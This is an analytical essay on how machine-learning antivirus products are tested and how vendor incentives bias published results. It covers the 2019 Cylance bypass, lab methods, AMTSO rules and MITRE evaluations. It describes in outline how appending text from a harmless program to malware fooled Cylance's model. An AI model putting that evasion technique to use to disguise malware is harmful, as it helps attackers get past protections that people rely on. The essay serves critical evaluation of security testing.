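In 2019, Cylance and a group of outsiders each measured how often the same kind of attack beat Cylance's antivirus program, CylancePROTECT, and a third party published the two figures together. BlackBerry had bought Cylance the year before. Cylance said its AI was superior to older methods and could predict attacks months or even years ahead.

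### The Cylance bypass

On 18 July 2019 Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, announced that it had found a way to make Cylance's antivirus product accept most malware. Its researchers Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini had taken the software apart and noticed that the model strongly favoured files resembling one popular, harmless program. Adding text from that program to the end of a malicious file was usually enough to change the verdict. The product scored files from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (benign). One well-known hacking tool went from −852 to +999, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution by masking malware*. Ashkenazy says in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the project, including the write-up, took about a week.

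The researchers believed that Cylance had given the popular program special treatment to prevent false alarms, which would help explain why the same addition worked on so many different files. When Kaspersky averaged the successful additions from its own study into a single one, only 17% of files escaped detection.

Accounts differ on how often Skylight's bypass of Cylance worked. Skylight's own summary, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, reports success on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and "close to 90%" of a larger sample of 384. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus* gives "over 83%" for the same 384 files, and Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, gives 84%. The last two could be the same result, since 321 of 384 files is 83.6%. "Close to 90%" would mean about 20 more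 files, perhaps because Skylight counted success in more than one way.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US group that publishes notices of security flaws, gives two success rates for the bypass in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The bypass reportedly worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested, while Cylance reported 50% from internal testing. CERT/CC doesn't describe a test of its own, so both figures come from parties with an interest in the result.

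The gap alone doesn't show that Cylance played down the problem. CERT/CC doesn't say whether the two sides used the same files, or how many Cylance tested. They may also have measured different things. Cylance's figure is for "bypass creation success", which could mean the share of attempts that produced a working bypass rather than the share of files that one bypass disguised. Chance is a less likely explanation. If the true rate were 85%, a test of just ten files would produce five or fewer successes only about 1% of the time.

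CERT/CC judged that the attacker's effort would be low "either way", because even an unskilled attacker could add text to a file without rewriting the malware. If outcomes are independent, an attacker who has three malicious programs and needs one to get through has an 88% chance of success at Cylance's rate and a 99.7% chance at Skylight's. The difference between the two rates matters more to a customer facing many altered files, since the model would catch 50 out of 100 at Cylance's rate but only 15 at Skylight's.

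### One component or the whole product?

Skylight called its method a "universal bypass". Cylance at first suggested that the researchers might have misconfigured the product, but soon confirmed the problem. On 21 July BlackBerry Cylance (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said the technique got past "one of the anti-malware components" in "certain circumstances".

Skylight and Cylance disagreed partly over the meaning of "universal". A bypass can be universal because one addition disguises almost any file, or because it gets a file past every layer of a product. Skylight had good evidence for something close to the first meaning. It had much less for the second, because the published accounts report scores and verdicts but don't describe running all 384 altered files on a protected computer to see whether they did harm. Cylance denied in its statement that the bypass was universal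 in the second sense, but didn't refute the first. Its phrase "certain circumstances" also understates how often the method worked, which was half the time in Cylance's own tests.

It is generally reasonable for vendors to want testers to use the whole product. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Dynamic Testing* (2016), from the industry's testing-standards body, says that exposing a computer to a live threat is more realistic than scanning files, because it mimics what happens on a victim's machine. But this shows only that a component test is incomplete. To show that customers were protected, Cylance would have had to run the altered files against the full product and publish how many it stopped. Its statement doesn't give that number. Kaspersky made a similar argument about its own experiment, also without giving a number.

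The effect of such a bypass depends on how much the product relies on its AI model, as Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity. He thought that Symantec and Trend Micro relied too little on AI to be at risk, but suspected that products from Deep Instinct and Endgame could be vulnerable to the same process. These were educated guesses, since Skylight hadn't tested any of the four. Still, a vendor that sells its model as the main reason to buy the product can't easily dismiss an attack on the model as an attack on one component.

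### The fix, and how far it went

Cylance fixed its cloud-based scoring within three days and said it would update the software on customers' machines over the next few. It described three changes:

- The part of the product that reads a file now checks for signs that somebody has manipulated its features.
- The model can detect when certain features have too much influence on the score.
- The model no longer uses the features that were easiest to tamper with.

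In a statement that CERT/CC printed with its notice, Cylance called the vulnerability "fully remediated". CERT/CC was much less confident. It expected the patch to stop the particular text Skylight had used and to make similar bypasses harder to find, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" leave enough room for tampering. It advised customers to install the patch and add other layers of protection. CISA's *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), a short alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, referred users to CERT/CC's notice and Cylance's page about the fix.

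CERT/CC's doubt was an inference from the resemblance between Cylance's neural network and image-recognition networks that researchers had already fooled. CERT/CC acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make such attacks harder. Demetrio and colleagues later used small changes to evade most of the Windows detectors they tested, which supports the general point but doesn't show how well Cylance's patch worked.

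Ashkenazy had predicted that Cylance could quickly block the specific trick, but that removing the underlying bias would require different features, retraining and careful validation. Cylance's description of its fix includes some of that work. SearchSecurity asked Ashkenazy about the fix, but he hadn't replied by publication. The obvious next step was to study the patched product and try to design a new bypass, as Tramèr and colleagues did with academic defences. None of these accounts reports such a test, so they offer only Cylance's word that the problem was "fully remediated".

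### Outsiders have interests too

Skylight titled its post "Cylance, I Kill You" and published it without warning the company. Loeb called this "completely irresponsible" and thought Skylight had gained attention but lost credibility. He said researchers usually warn a company first, partly to avoid appearing to have a conflict of interest, such as a bet that its share price will fall. He didn't claim that Skylight had made such a bet.

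Skylight replied that it had found a bypass, not a software vulnerability, and that advance notice is less common for bypasses. It withheld the details an attacker would need and later gave them to Cylance. CERT/CC treated the problem as a vulnerability anyway. The disagreement matters because the usual disclosure rules were written for programming errors that a patch can remove, whereas a detector will always misclassify some files.

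Skylight's choice of target limits what we can learn from its result about other companies. Ashkenazy said that Cylance was easy to download, relied mainly on AI and was well enough known to make the point. Skylight also tried to get CrowdStrike's product but didn't test it because it was harder to obtain, so we can't tell from this work whether CrowdStrike's model would have done better.

Other companies also had something to gain from the story. SecurityWeek quoted Bromium's chief executive as saying that the news cast doubt on the whole idea of sorting code into good and bad. That conclusion favored Bromium, which sold protection based on isolating applications instead.

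These interests are a reason to distrust the word "universal", the choice of target and the commentary, but there is much less reason to doubt the bypass itself, because Cylance confirmed it.

An outsider can also be a direct competitor. Dark Reading's *Researchers Bypass Next-Generation Endpoint Protection* describes work by two employees of Deep Instinct, one of the companies whose products Ashkenazy had suspected were vulnerable. They developed an attack on the public *EMBER* detector, then used it to get known malware past several commercial products by changing only minor features of the files. They did not reverse-engineer those products. One of them said the research was meant "to protect our own product".

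Deep Instinct declined to name the products it had beaten, and the article gives no success rate and no result for Deep Instinct's own detector. Withholding the names spared the rivals embarrassment, but their customers couldn't find out whether they were affected, and the rivals couldn't publicly dispute the result. The work supports the claim that an attack built on a public model can sometimes transfer to commercial products, but it can't show that Deep Instinct's product is any better.

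### Why VirusTotal is a poor substitute for the product

Many outsiders test products by uploading files to VirusTotal, which is cheap and covers dozens of companies at once. According to Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015), VirusTotal itself says people shouldn't use the service to compare antivirus products. It runs command-line versions of the engines rather than the desktop programs most people use, and when an engine misses a file, another layer of protection may still stop it from running on a customer's machine.

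An engine on VirusTotal can also be stricter than the product. VirusTotal says that vendors very often configure their engines for the service, for example with stronger rules for suspicious files or with signatures they are still testing. A scan can therefore understate a product's protection because some of its layers are missing, or overstate its detection because the settings are aggressive. *A Comparative Analysis of VirusTotal and Desktop Antivirus Detection Capabilities* notes that researchers don't understand well how reliable these engines are compared with the desktop versions.

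This affects some of the evidence from earlier sections. Unit 42's rewritten script, which went from 13 detections to none, might still have triggered a behaviour monitor on a real computer. The six engines that flagged packed files whether or not the files were malicious may have been stricter on VirusTotal than they are for customers. But Virus Bulletin points out that spam filters and web security products typically use the command-line version, so a VirusTotal result may better reflect how those products perform.

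### What the test laboratories measure

Test laboratories such as AV-TEST, AV-Comparatives and SE Labs avoid many of these problems by installing the complete product and exposing it to threats.

AV-TEST awards up to six points each for protection, performance and usability. AV-TEST's *The best Windows antivirus software for business users* (2026) tested 15 products in January and February, with updates and cloud services available and all layers switched on. Thirteen received full marks for protection and the other two 5.5. AV-TEST's *Cyberattacks ransomware and infostealers hijacking a Windows automation tool* separately tested products against ransomware and data-stealing programs. Seven of the eight consumer products made no mistakes.

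AV-Comparatives' *Business Security Test March-April 2026* (2026) exposed 16 products to 200 live threats, such as malicious web addresses, and to 1,000 recent malware samples. Two products, from Bitdefender and Elastic, stopped all 200 live threats, but Elastic's raised six false alarms in that test, compared with two for Bitdefender's. In a separate check on uncommon and non-business software, Elastic's product wrongly flagged between 31 and 65 programs, while Bitdefender's flagged at most five.

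For its *Security Evaluation Test Report Enterprise Endpoint Security* (2026), SE Labs tested six products between April and June, each against 75 public threats and 25 targeted attacks. The public threats are widespread ones that the laboratory finds active on the internet. It delivers them by the same route, so a malicious email arrives as an email. For the targeted attacks, its staff use freely available hacking tools to try to gain a first foothold, then steal data and take control of the machine.

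| Test | Products | Threats | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV-TEST, January–February 2026 | 15 | Real-world threats | 5.5 to 6 points out of 6 |
| AV-Comparatives, live threats, March–April 2026 | 16 | 200 | 95.5% to 100% |
| AV-Comparatives, malware files, March 2026 | 16 | 1,000 | 96% to 100% |
| SE Labs, April–June 2026 | 6 | 75 public, 25 targeted | 98% to 100% |

Small differences near the top of these tables mean little. A product that missed three of the 200 threats may be just as good as one that missed none, because by the rule of three, stopping all 200 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%. Elastic reports that its product blocked 399 of 400 threats over the longer period from March to June.

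Totals can also hide the more informative failures. Microsoft's product stopped 98 of SE Labs' 100 attacks, but both misses were among the 25 targeted ones, so it failed on 8% of those. Even a product that stopped all 25 could have a true failure rate of about 11%. All six products received the laboratory's top award.

The results also depend on the products' settings, which vendors choose for AV-Comparatives' business tests. CrowdStrike had protection set to maximum. AV-Comparatives makes each vendor keep one configuration for the whole series, so a vendor can't use strict settings for the protection test and lenient ones for the speed test. But it warns that the results apply only to those settings, and a customer who keeps the defaults may get different protection.

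### Who pays, and what the rules require

Vendors are customers of the laboratories that test their products. SE Labs sells consultancy to "partner" companies, which may receive detailed data to help them improve their products and permission to use its award logos in marketing. It gives other tested vendors enough free data to check that their results are accurate. AV-Comparatives runs focused penetration tests each year, and vendors that want certification apply to take part.

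AMTSO tries to control the resulting conflicts of interest through disclosure. The 2019 version of its *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* requires a laboratory to send vendors a test plan in advance, covering the test's purpose, method and scoring, and where the samples come from. The published results must state who funded the test, any material conflicts of interest and what other services vendors could have bought. A vendor can ask to be left out, but the laboratory doesn't have to agree.

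Vendors have duties as well, and more if they choose to become "participants". Participants may check how the laboratory has configured their product and publish comments on the results, but they must disclose any feature that interferes with accurate testing and any important difference between the tested product and the one customers get. No vendor in a test, participant or not, may change its product during the test specifically to affect the result.

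The standard lets a laboratory offer early results, evidence and the chance to dispute failures only to clients who buy extra services, as long as the test plan says so. If only paying vendors can challenge mistakes, the scores may favour them, even when every correction is justified. The laboratory has to disclose any such difference in treatment alongside the scores.

AMTSO also states that the standard doesn't guarantee that test results are accurate. Ten of the 15 people in the group that drafted the 2019 version worked for security vendors, and two worked for test laboratories. Two Cylance employees had contributed to earlier versions. Customers rely on the test results but had little direct say in the standard, though that doesn't make the standard bad.

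AMTSO has since confirmed that SE Labs' spring test complied with version 1.3 of the standard. AMTSO's *SE Labs Q2 2026 Endpoint Protection* (2026), which covers business and consumer products, lists two vendors as participants and 20 as "included". AMTSO's *MRG Effitas Q2 2026 360 Degree Assessment and Certification* (2026) lists two participants and six included vendors, the same split as in MRG Effitas' consumer test. Few vendors therefore took on the additional duties, although the others may have dealt with the laboratories in other ways.

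Compliant tests can also have inconsistent records. The 2019 version requires at least five business days' notice before a test starts, but AMTSO's entry for the SE Labs test lists a start date of 9 April and a notice date of 15 April. Version 1.3 may have changed the rule, or there may have been an earlier notice that the entry doesn't list. The legitimate software table in SE Labs' report includes ESET, which wasn't one of the six products tested, and leaves out Trellix, which was. This looks like a leftover from another edition and doesn't affect the protection scores.

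### Does any laboratory attack the model?

A test of adaptive attacks on the machine-learning part would have to let the attacker study each detector, change a malicious file in response to its verdicts and keep trying. None of the three laboratories' tests described here does this.

SE Labs rules out unique malware most clearly, writing that "we do not write unique malware" and that there is therefore no technical reason for any vendor to do poorly. It also observes that real intruders don't need new malware and increasingly combine familiar tools, persuasion and ordinary system functions, which fits the evidence that criminals mostly rely on old methods. But a high score in a test without unique malware is weak evidence that a product would stop an attacker who prepares a new file specifically for it.

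The closest thing to an evasion test is AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025). In September and October 2025, the laboratory built 15 attacks that used encryption, imitation of legitimate programs and other kinds of disguise, and carried them out by hand against complete products. An attack succeeded if it gave the attacker a stable connection to the victim's computer. The laboratory also recorded when each product stepped in:

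| Product | Stopped before running | Stopped as it started | Stopped after it had acted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ESET | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| CrowdStrike | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Avast | 8 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Kaspersky | 6 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| NetSecurity | 1 | 8 | 0 | 6 |

These results show why component and whole-product tests can produce such different detection rates. CrowdStrike's product stopped 7 of the 15 attacks before they ran and the other 8 as they started. A tester who only scanned the files would have reported a detection rate of 47% for a product that stopped all 15. Across all six products, scanning accounted for 46 of the 80 attacks stopped. But the table doesn't show how many of those the machine-learning models caught, because signatures and other rules can also stop a file before it runs.

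The test was an optional extra, and AV-Comparatives says the vendors who joined were confident that their products could stop such attacks. Only six took part, compared with 16 in the business test the following spring, so the results probably overstate how well the industry as a whole would perform. Even a product that stopped all 15 attacks could have a true failure rate of about 18%.

AV-Comparatives ran the same 15 attacks against every product. It doesn't report revising an attack after a product blocked it, or designing one around a particular model's weaknesses. It says it would counter any product that adapted to the test environment, but this is to prevent cheating. The theme of its focused penetration test for 2025 was "Defense Evasion", which meant tampering with the security product rather than disguising a file from its detector.

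Fairness may be part of the reason. Under AMTSO's standard, laboratories are supposed to treat all products equally, which is simple when the products all face the same threats. In an adaptive test each product would face different attacks, and a low score might mean only that the testers had understood that product better. A laboratory could allow the same number of hours and attempts for each product, but the result would still depend on the testers' skill, as it did in the MLSEC phishing contest. Laboratories or vendors may also run adaptive tests privately, since the standard allows for tests whose results nobody intends to publish.

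A model that is easy to fool can therefore still get good laboratory scores. Suppose one in 1,000 real threats uses a bypass that always works against a product. A random sample of 200 threats would contain no such attack about 82% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 would contain none about 37% of the time. Even if one appeared among the 200, the product could still score 99.5%. The score would fall noticeably only after many criminals had started using the bypass.

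## How do commercial incentives shape what gets published?

Test laboratories rarely run adaptive attacks against a particular model, so most evidence about such attacks comes from the vendor, which sees the result before deciding whether to publish it. Selective publication, in which results are released or withheld according to how favorable they are, can make even an accurate result nearly worthless as evidence.

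### What a published pass is worth

Suppose a robust detector passes a certain test 90% of the time and a fragile one passes it 30% of the time. A buyer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a vendor's detector is robust. If the vendor announces a single test in advance and the detector passes, the buyer's estimate rises to 75%, because a robust detector is three times as likely to pass as a fragile one.

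Now suppose the vendor quietly runs five independent tests and publishes only a pass. A robust detector will almost certainly pass at least one. A fragile detector fails all five only 17% of the time (0.7^5), so it gives the vendor something to publish the other 83%. The published pass multiplies the odds by only

(1 − 0.1^5) / (1 − 0.7^5) ≈ 1.2

and the buyer's estimate should rise to about 55%.

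| Tests run, with only a pass published | Factor on the odds | Estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 10 | 1.03 | 51% |

Five tests of one detector wouldn't be fully independent, because a detector that fails one test is likely to fail a similar one. If all five always agreed, running them would give the vendor no better chance of a good result than running one. But the vendor also chooses the threshold, the malware collection, the attacker's knowledge and the measure of success, and each choice is another chance to get a good result.

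Buyers usually don't know how many tests there were. A buyer who thinks one test and five tests are equally likely should revise their estimate to about 63%.

Publishing every result can help a vendor with a good product. Four passes and one failure multiply the odds that the product is good by 3^4 × (0.1/0.7), or about 11.6, which raises the estimate to 92%, compared with 75% after a single pass. But the vendor benefits only if buyers believe that there were no other tests.

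Selection between vendors hides failures but doesn't weaken a published pass as evidence of robustness. Suppose ten vendors have robust detectors and ten have fragile ones, and each runs one test and publishes the result only if the detector passes. If nine robust detectors and three fragile ones pass, each published pass still means a 75% chance that the detector is robust, because no vendor had a second try. But buyers see twelve passes and no failures, even though only 60% of the detectors passed.

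### Test files chosen by the vendor

A vendor can also influence a test that somebody else runs by supplying the files. SecurityWeek's *Cylance Battles Malware Testing Industry* recounts a 2017 case that the news site Ars Technica uncovered. Cylance gave a prospective customer 48 malware samples for comparing products. Its own product flagged all 48, and competitors' products flagged fewer. The engineer running the comparison became suspicious of nine files. When the customer, Ars Technica and independent researchers examined them, they found malware in only two. The engineer came to believe that Cylance was trying to close the sale with files that only its own product would flag.

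The seven other files could have reversed the result, because a rival that correctly flagged only the 41 real samples would have scored 85% against Cylance's 100%.

Cylance's product flagged all seven benign files in the 48-file test set, if damaged malware counts as benign. SecurityWeek reported a "false positive rate of just over 14.5%", but that figure divides the seven files by all 48. Dividing by the benign files alone gives 100%. Neither figure indicates how the product treats ordinary software, and no company could use a product that flagged 14.5% of harmless files.

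AV-TEST's December 2015 examination of Cylance's product provides slightly better evidence on false alarms. According to Sophos, a Cylance competitor, the product raised 26 false alarms, compared with a group average of 3.

Cylance said the bad samples were an accident. Its vice-president Chad Skipper said the company packed known malware to turn it into something other products hadn't seen, and that packing sometimes broke the file. According to a Cylance post about broken samples, an automated system downloaded malware that at least ten antivirus products already recognised, then packed it. Packing a file that was already packed could stop it from running. Cylance built the system for its own testing, but after a couple of months the files also went to partners and prospective customers. Cylance says it then switched to a process that starts with working malware and checks that each altered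 sample still works.

This explanation is plausible, and it may also explain why the product flagged files that did nothing. Aghakhani and colleagues found that some detectors treat packing itself as a sign of malware. Such detectors would flag a packed file whether or not it still ran. Nobody has shown that Cylance's product worked this way on the seven files.

Even without the broken files, the test would have favoured Cylance. Repacking familiar malware defeats products that look files up by an exact fingerprint, the weakness Cylance told customers its rivals had. Criminals also repack malware, so the test is a fair measure of one ability, but it leaves out everything the older products might have done better.

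Cylance complained in turn that most independent tests favoured established vendors, because those vendors already knew the malware on the industry's shared lists. David Harley, an independent researcher, told SecurityWeek that laboratories mainly use such lists to certify products rather than compare them. He said that even a test based only on shared lists would be more accurate than one based on a single vendor's samples that included many "garbage files". Vikram Phatak, who ran the test laboratory NSS Labs, was the only person quoted who defended Cylance, and he thought its approach was sound but poorly executed.

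Cylance's other numbers were also hard to check. iTnews' *Sophos and Cylance in public fight over cheating* reports Skipper's claim that the product had stopped all but 12 of 3,700 samples in one session, a miss rate of 0.3%. Cylance hadn't published the full test criteria. Its co-founder Ryan Permeh denied that the company gamed tests and urged customers to run their own, which is good advice if customers also find their own test files.

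### Permission to test

Outsiders need a copy of a product before they can publish a comparison, and vendors attach conditions to those copies. Licence terms kept Fleshman and colleagues from naming the four antivirus products in their packing study, so customers couldn't learn whether theirs was the one that missed 39% of packed malware.

Sophos gives its side of a 2016 dispute with Cylance, which had been staging public demonstrations in which it beat other companies' products. Sophos says a customer at one demonstration asked to see the settings and found that somebody had switched off important default protections. Sophos's product won once they were restored. Sophos then ran its own comparison and posted a video. Cylance contacted the reseller that had supplied Sophos with Cylance's software, raised concerns about the licence and, by Sophos's account, threatened "retribution" unless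 the video came down. Sophos removed it for the reseller's sake.

Sophos had an obvious interest in this story, and it accuses Cylance of breaking licences too, by using rivals' products in its demonstrations, which implies that Sophos's own licence restricted such comparisons. Sophos also cites a test it had commissioned from the laboratory MRG Effitas, in which its product blocked 97% of very new malware and Cylance's blocked 91%, but it doesn't say how many samples were tested. Readers can't know whether Sophos would have mentioned the test if Cylance's product had done better.

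CrowdStrike hired NSS Labs in 2016 to test its Falcon product privately, but ended the arrangement over the quality of the work, after tests in which legitimate programs such as Skype were labeled malicious. NSS Labs obtained Falcon through a reseller and tested it anyway for a public report. On 10 February 2017, CrowdStrike sued in federal court in Delaware to block publication. The judge refused, as The Register's *SaaS-y security outfit CrowdStrike falls out of love with test lab* (2017) reported, and NSS Labs published the report that month with a "caution" rating for Falcon.

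The case ended in May 2019 with a confidential settlement. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) quotes the retraction, in which NSS Labs admitted that the test was incomplete and that the tester hadn't properly switched on Falcon's prevention features. NSS Labs also apologised.

If the features were off, CrowdStrike was right to object, because a product will do badly with its protection disabled. But NSS Labs made the admission as part of a settlement whose other terms are secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of it came from re-examining the test and how much from wanting the lawsuit to end. Customers had a bad score for two years and then none, and the accounts of the settlement don't mention a new test with the right settings.

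NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and AMTSO in September 2018, alleging that they had conspired to keep the vendors' products away from laboratories that didn't follow AMTSO's standard. SearchSecurity's *CrowdStrike, NSS Labs settle legal disputes over product testing* reports that CrowdStrike, Symantec and AMTSO denied this. A judge in California dismissed the claims in August 2019, partly because NSS Labs hadn't shown how the alleged conspiracy harmed the market, but allowed the company to amend them. It dropped the suit instead. NSS Labs (2019) said it had found evidence of vendors conspiring to avoid independent tests, but no court weighed that evidence.

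Vendors tended to judge the laboratory by how well their products scored. CrowdStrike called it a "pay-for-play, for-profit business" in a statement to SecurityWeek, a year after paying it for private tests. Anup Ghosh, the founder of another vendor, Invincea, praised the laboratory's work and said he was excited about how well his product had done.

### MITRE's evaluations lose their participants

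Vendors can also decline to take part in a test. MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATLAS catalogue, also maintains ATT&CK, a better-known catalogue of the techniques that real attackers use against computer networks. Since 2019 it has run the ATT&CK Evaluations, which measure how well commercial products detect those techniques. For each round, MITRE's staff choose real hacking groups, reconstruct their methods from public reports and use them to attack a network that the product is protecting. Trifiletti emphasises in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that participation is voluntary and that MITRE doesn't rank the products.

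Vendors know a good deal about MITRE's evaluations in advance. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) calls the evaluations "a kind of open-book test", because MITRE announces the threat beforehand, though MITRE's Lex Crumpton told Dark Reading that vendors don't know which of the listed techniques MITRE will pick. CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors* reports that vendors in the 2024 round also had a day to change their products' settings between the detection phase and a second phase with new attacks.

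Techzine's figures for the main test, called Enterprise, show how participation fell:

| Year | Vendors | Detection results |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 | 75% on average |
| 2023 | 29 | 73% on average |
| 2024 | 19 | Under 50% for two-thirds of vendors |
| 2025 | 11 | Almost 100% on average |

(Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, dates the 30 participants to 2023.)

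Techzine attributes the jump in 2025 to weaker vendors leaving. For example, if six of 19 products detect 95% of an attack and the other 13 detect 40%, the average is 57%. If the 13 leave, the average rises to 95% without any product improving. Only eight of the 19 vendors from 2024 came back, and three others joined them, which is consistent with Techzine's explanation. But MITRE tests different attacks each year, so the change in tests may account for part of the jump.

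Some of the most successful vendors were also absent. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would skip the round to focus on its internal security programme and new products. On 12 September SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted its engineers to work on customers' needs and its product plans, and Palo Alto Networks gave much the same reason. None of the three criticised the test. In the same statement, Palo Alto Networks advertised its "100% technique-level detections" in earlier MITRE rounds and its good results from SE Labs and AV-Comparatives.

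Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, gave further reasons for the withdrawals in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). Taking part requires a lot of staff time, he said, and MITRE had let lapse a forum where vendors helped set the test's goals. He also conceded that MITRE tries to make each round harder than the last and sometimes misjudges the balance. An average near 100% would be strange if the 2025 round was too hard, unless most of the vendors who would have struggled had already left.

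Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, said the evaluations had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity rather than better security. CrowdStrike itself took part that year. The three companies may also have left because a vendor that has already advertised a perfect result can't improve on it and could easily do worse, but nothing they said confirms this.

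### How to get 100%

MITRE publishes data without naming a winner, so vendors can choose their own measure of success. According to Techzine, Palo Alto Networks claimed the only perfect score in 2023, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% by counting attack steps that their products had recorded without raising an alert.

The analyst firm Forrester objected to such claims after the next round. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) reproduces a passage in which Forrester analyst Allie Mellen says a vendor claiming 100% is probably showing only the results that suit it, using settings that would be unworkable for a real customer, or treating an exercise in improvement as a competition. Forrester's *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* (2024) points out that full detection isn't even desirable, because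 some of the techniques on MITRE's list are things administrators do every day, and a product that alerted on each one would overwhelm its users with false alarms.

Some products in the 2024 round came close to that. William Booth, who managed the evaluations, told CyberScoop that certain vendors had detected 100% of the attack steps with a false positive rate of 90%. An alert from such a product multiplies the odds that an attack is happening by 100/90, or about 1.1, so it is even less informative than the best of five secret tests. Techzine reports that some vendors deliberately turned background noise into alerts to suit MITRE's criteria.

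MITRE changed the 2025 round to reward fewer, more useful alerts, and it kept a test of only harmless activity. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* names three vendors whose products blocked some of that activity: Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos. Mitchell (2025), in *CrowdStrike hits 100% in latest MITRE ATT&CK tests*, reports CrowdStrike's claim of 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. CrowdStrike is not among the three vendors, which supports its claim of no false positives.

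Still, "100% protection" here means stopping only five attacks. MITRE planned seven protection tests, but one was the check on harmless activity, and MITRE dropped another because the attack was too hard to tell from legitimate administration. Even if the remaining five were a random sample of real attacks, stopping all of them would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45%.

### What happened in 2026

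MITRE has tried to repair its relations with the industry. Clancy promised to bring back the vendor forum for the 2026 round, and in February MITRE (2026) formed an advisory council to oversee the long-term future of ATT&CK. In May the vendor Field Effect (2026) announced that it would take part in that year's evaluations, so the programme was continuing, but this doesn't show that the Enterprise test has recovered. Field Effect says it also took part in 2024, but it wasn't one of the 19 vendors in that year's Enterprise round, so it may be referring to a different MITRE evaluation.

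Some vendors have joined a competing test, PIVOT, which SE Labs launched on 15 September. It follows complete attacks modelled on known hacking groups and records how far each one gets. Poireault names Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos as participants. Testing began in July, and SE Labs planned to finish in October and publish in January 2027.

PIVOT's rules deal with some of the problems at MITRE. According to SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics*, the laboratory keeps the choice of hacking groups secret until testing is over, which makes it harder to tune a product for the test. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence before publication. SE Labs has promised to publish the full results of every vendor in the round, so a participant that does badly shouldn't be able to withhold its score.

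SE Labs ran a private pilot first, so vendors could still decide afterward whether to enter the public test. Cisco and Trend Micro took part in the pilot but aren't among the vendors SE Labs names for the public round. That list may be incomplete, or they may have stayed out for reasons other than poor results. But if vendors that do badly in a pilot tend to skip the public test, the published average will overstate how well the industry performs, even though each published score is genuine.

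### Why a vendor might publish bad news

Vendors sometimes have a commercial reason to publish their own failures, because a careful account of a weakness advertises the skill of the people who found it. Kaspersky reported that its attack hid most of the malware its own network had caught, and that its new check for poisoned training data missed a delayed attack. Both results are credible because a company gains little by inventing failures. However, publishing them did Kaspersky limited harm, since the malware network was only a stand-in.

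In theory, reputation could force every vendor to publish its test results, through a process economists call unravelling. If buyers know that a vendor has run a test, they will treat silence as a sign of failure. Vendors with good results will therefore publish, which makes those that stay silent look worse. The best of those will then publish too, and so on down to the weakest.

How much buyers can infer from a vendor's silence depends on whether they know it has run a test. Using the same invented pass rates as before, suppose every vendor runs one test and publishes only a pass. Silence then lowers a buyer's estimate of the chance that a detector is robust from 50% to 12.5%. If only one vendor in ten runs the test and buyers don't know which, silence lowers the estimate only to about 48%. Since outsiders rarely learn about internal tests, a vendor that hides a bad result loses almost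 no credibility with buyers. Outsiders can see when a vendor withdraws from a public test such as MITRE's, which may be why three large companies felt they had to explain their withdrawals.

Some secrecy protects customers. If a vendor published a working attack before every customer had the fix, criminals could use it. Skylight Cyber held back the key details of its Cylance bypass for this reason. Some defences, like Gmail's, also depend on a secret key.

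These reasons for withholding methods rarely apply to results. The figures vendors most often leave out are false positive rates, baselines and the number of attempts, none of which would help a criminal build an attack. A success rate, however, might show criminals which product to target, especially if only one vendor published its rate. Competitors would also use it against the vendor, as Bromium did with the Cylance bypass. The first vendor to be fully open would therefore be at a disadvantage that it wouldn't face if all vendors were equally open.

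Google had already put its best defence into Gmail when it described the attack, and Unit 42 had retrained its detector. Results that a vendor withholds because it has no fix are the hardest to judge. An unfixed weakness is the most dangerous kind to reveal and also the most embarrassing, so an outsider can't tell which reason kept the vendor from publishing.

### How large is the bias?

Researchers have measured how sponsorship affects published results in medicine. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked,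 about 76 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

The sponsored studies did not score worse on the usual checks for poor method, so those checks couldn't explain the difference. A company can run a sound trial and still tilt the result, for example by comparing its drug with a weak alternative. Similarly, a security vendor can test its detector carefully but against a weak attacker.

Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for security vendors, and the medical figure can't simply be applied to them. Medical journals have published thousands of trials, including enough independent ones on similar questions to allow comparison, but hardly any vendor tests of detectors can be matched with an independent test. The clearest match is the Cylance bypass, where the outsiders' success rate was 1.7 times the vendor's, but this is a single case and the two rates may not be comparable.

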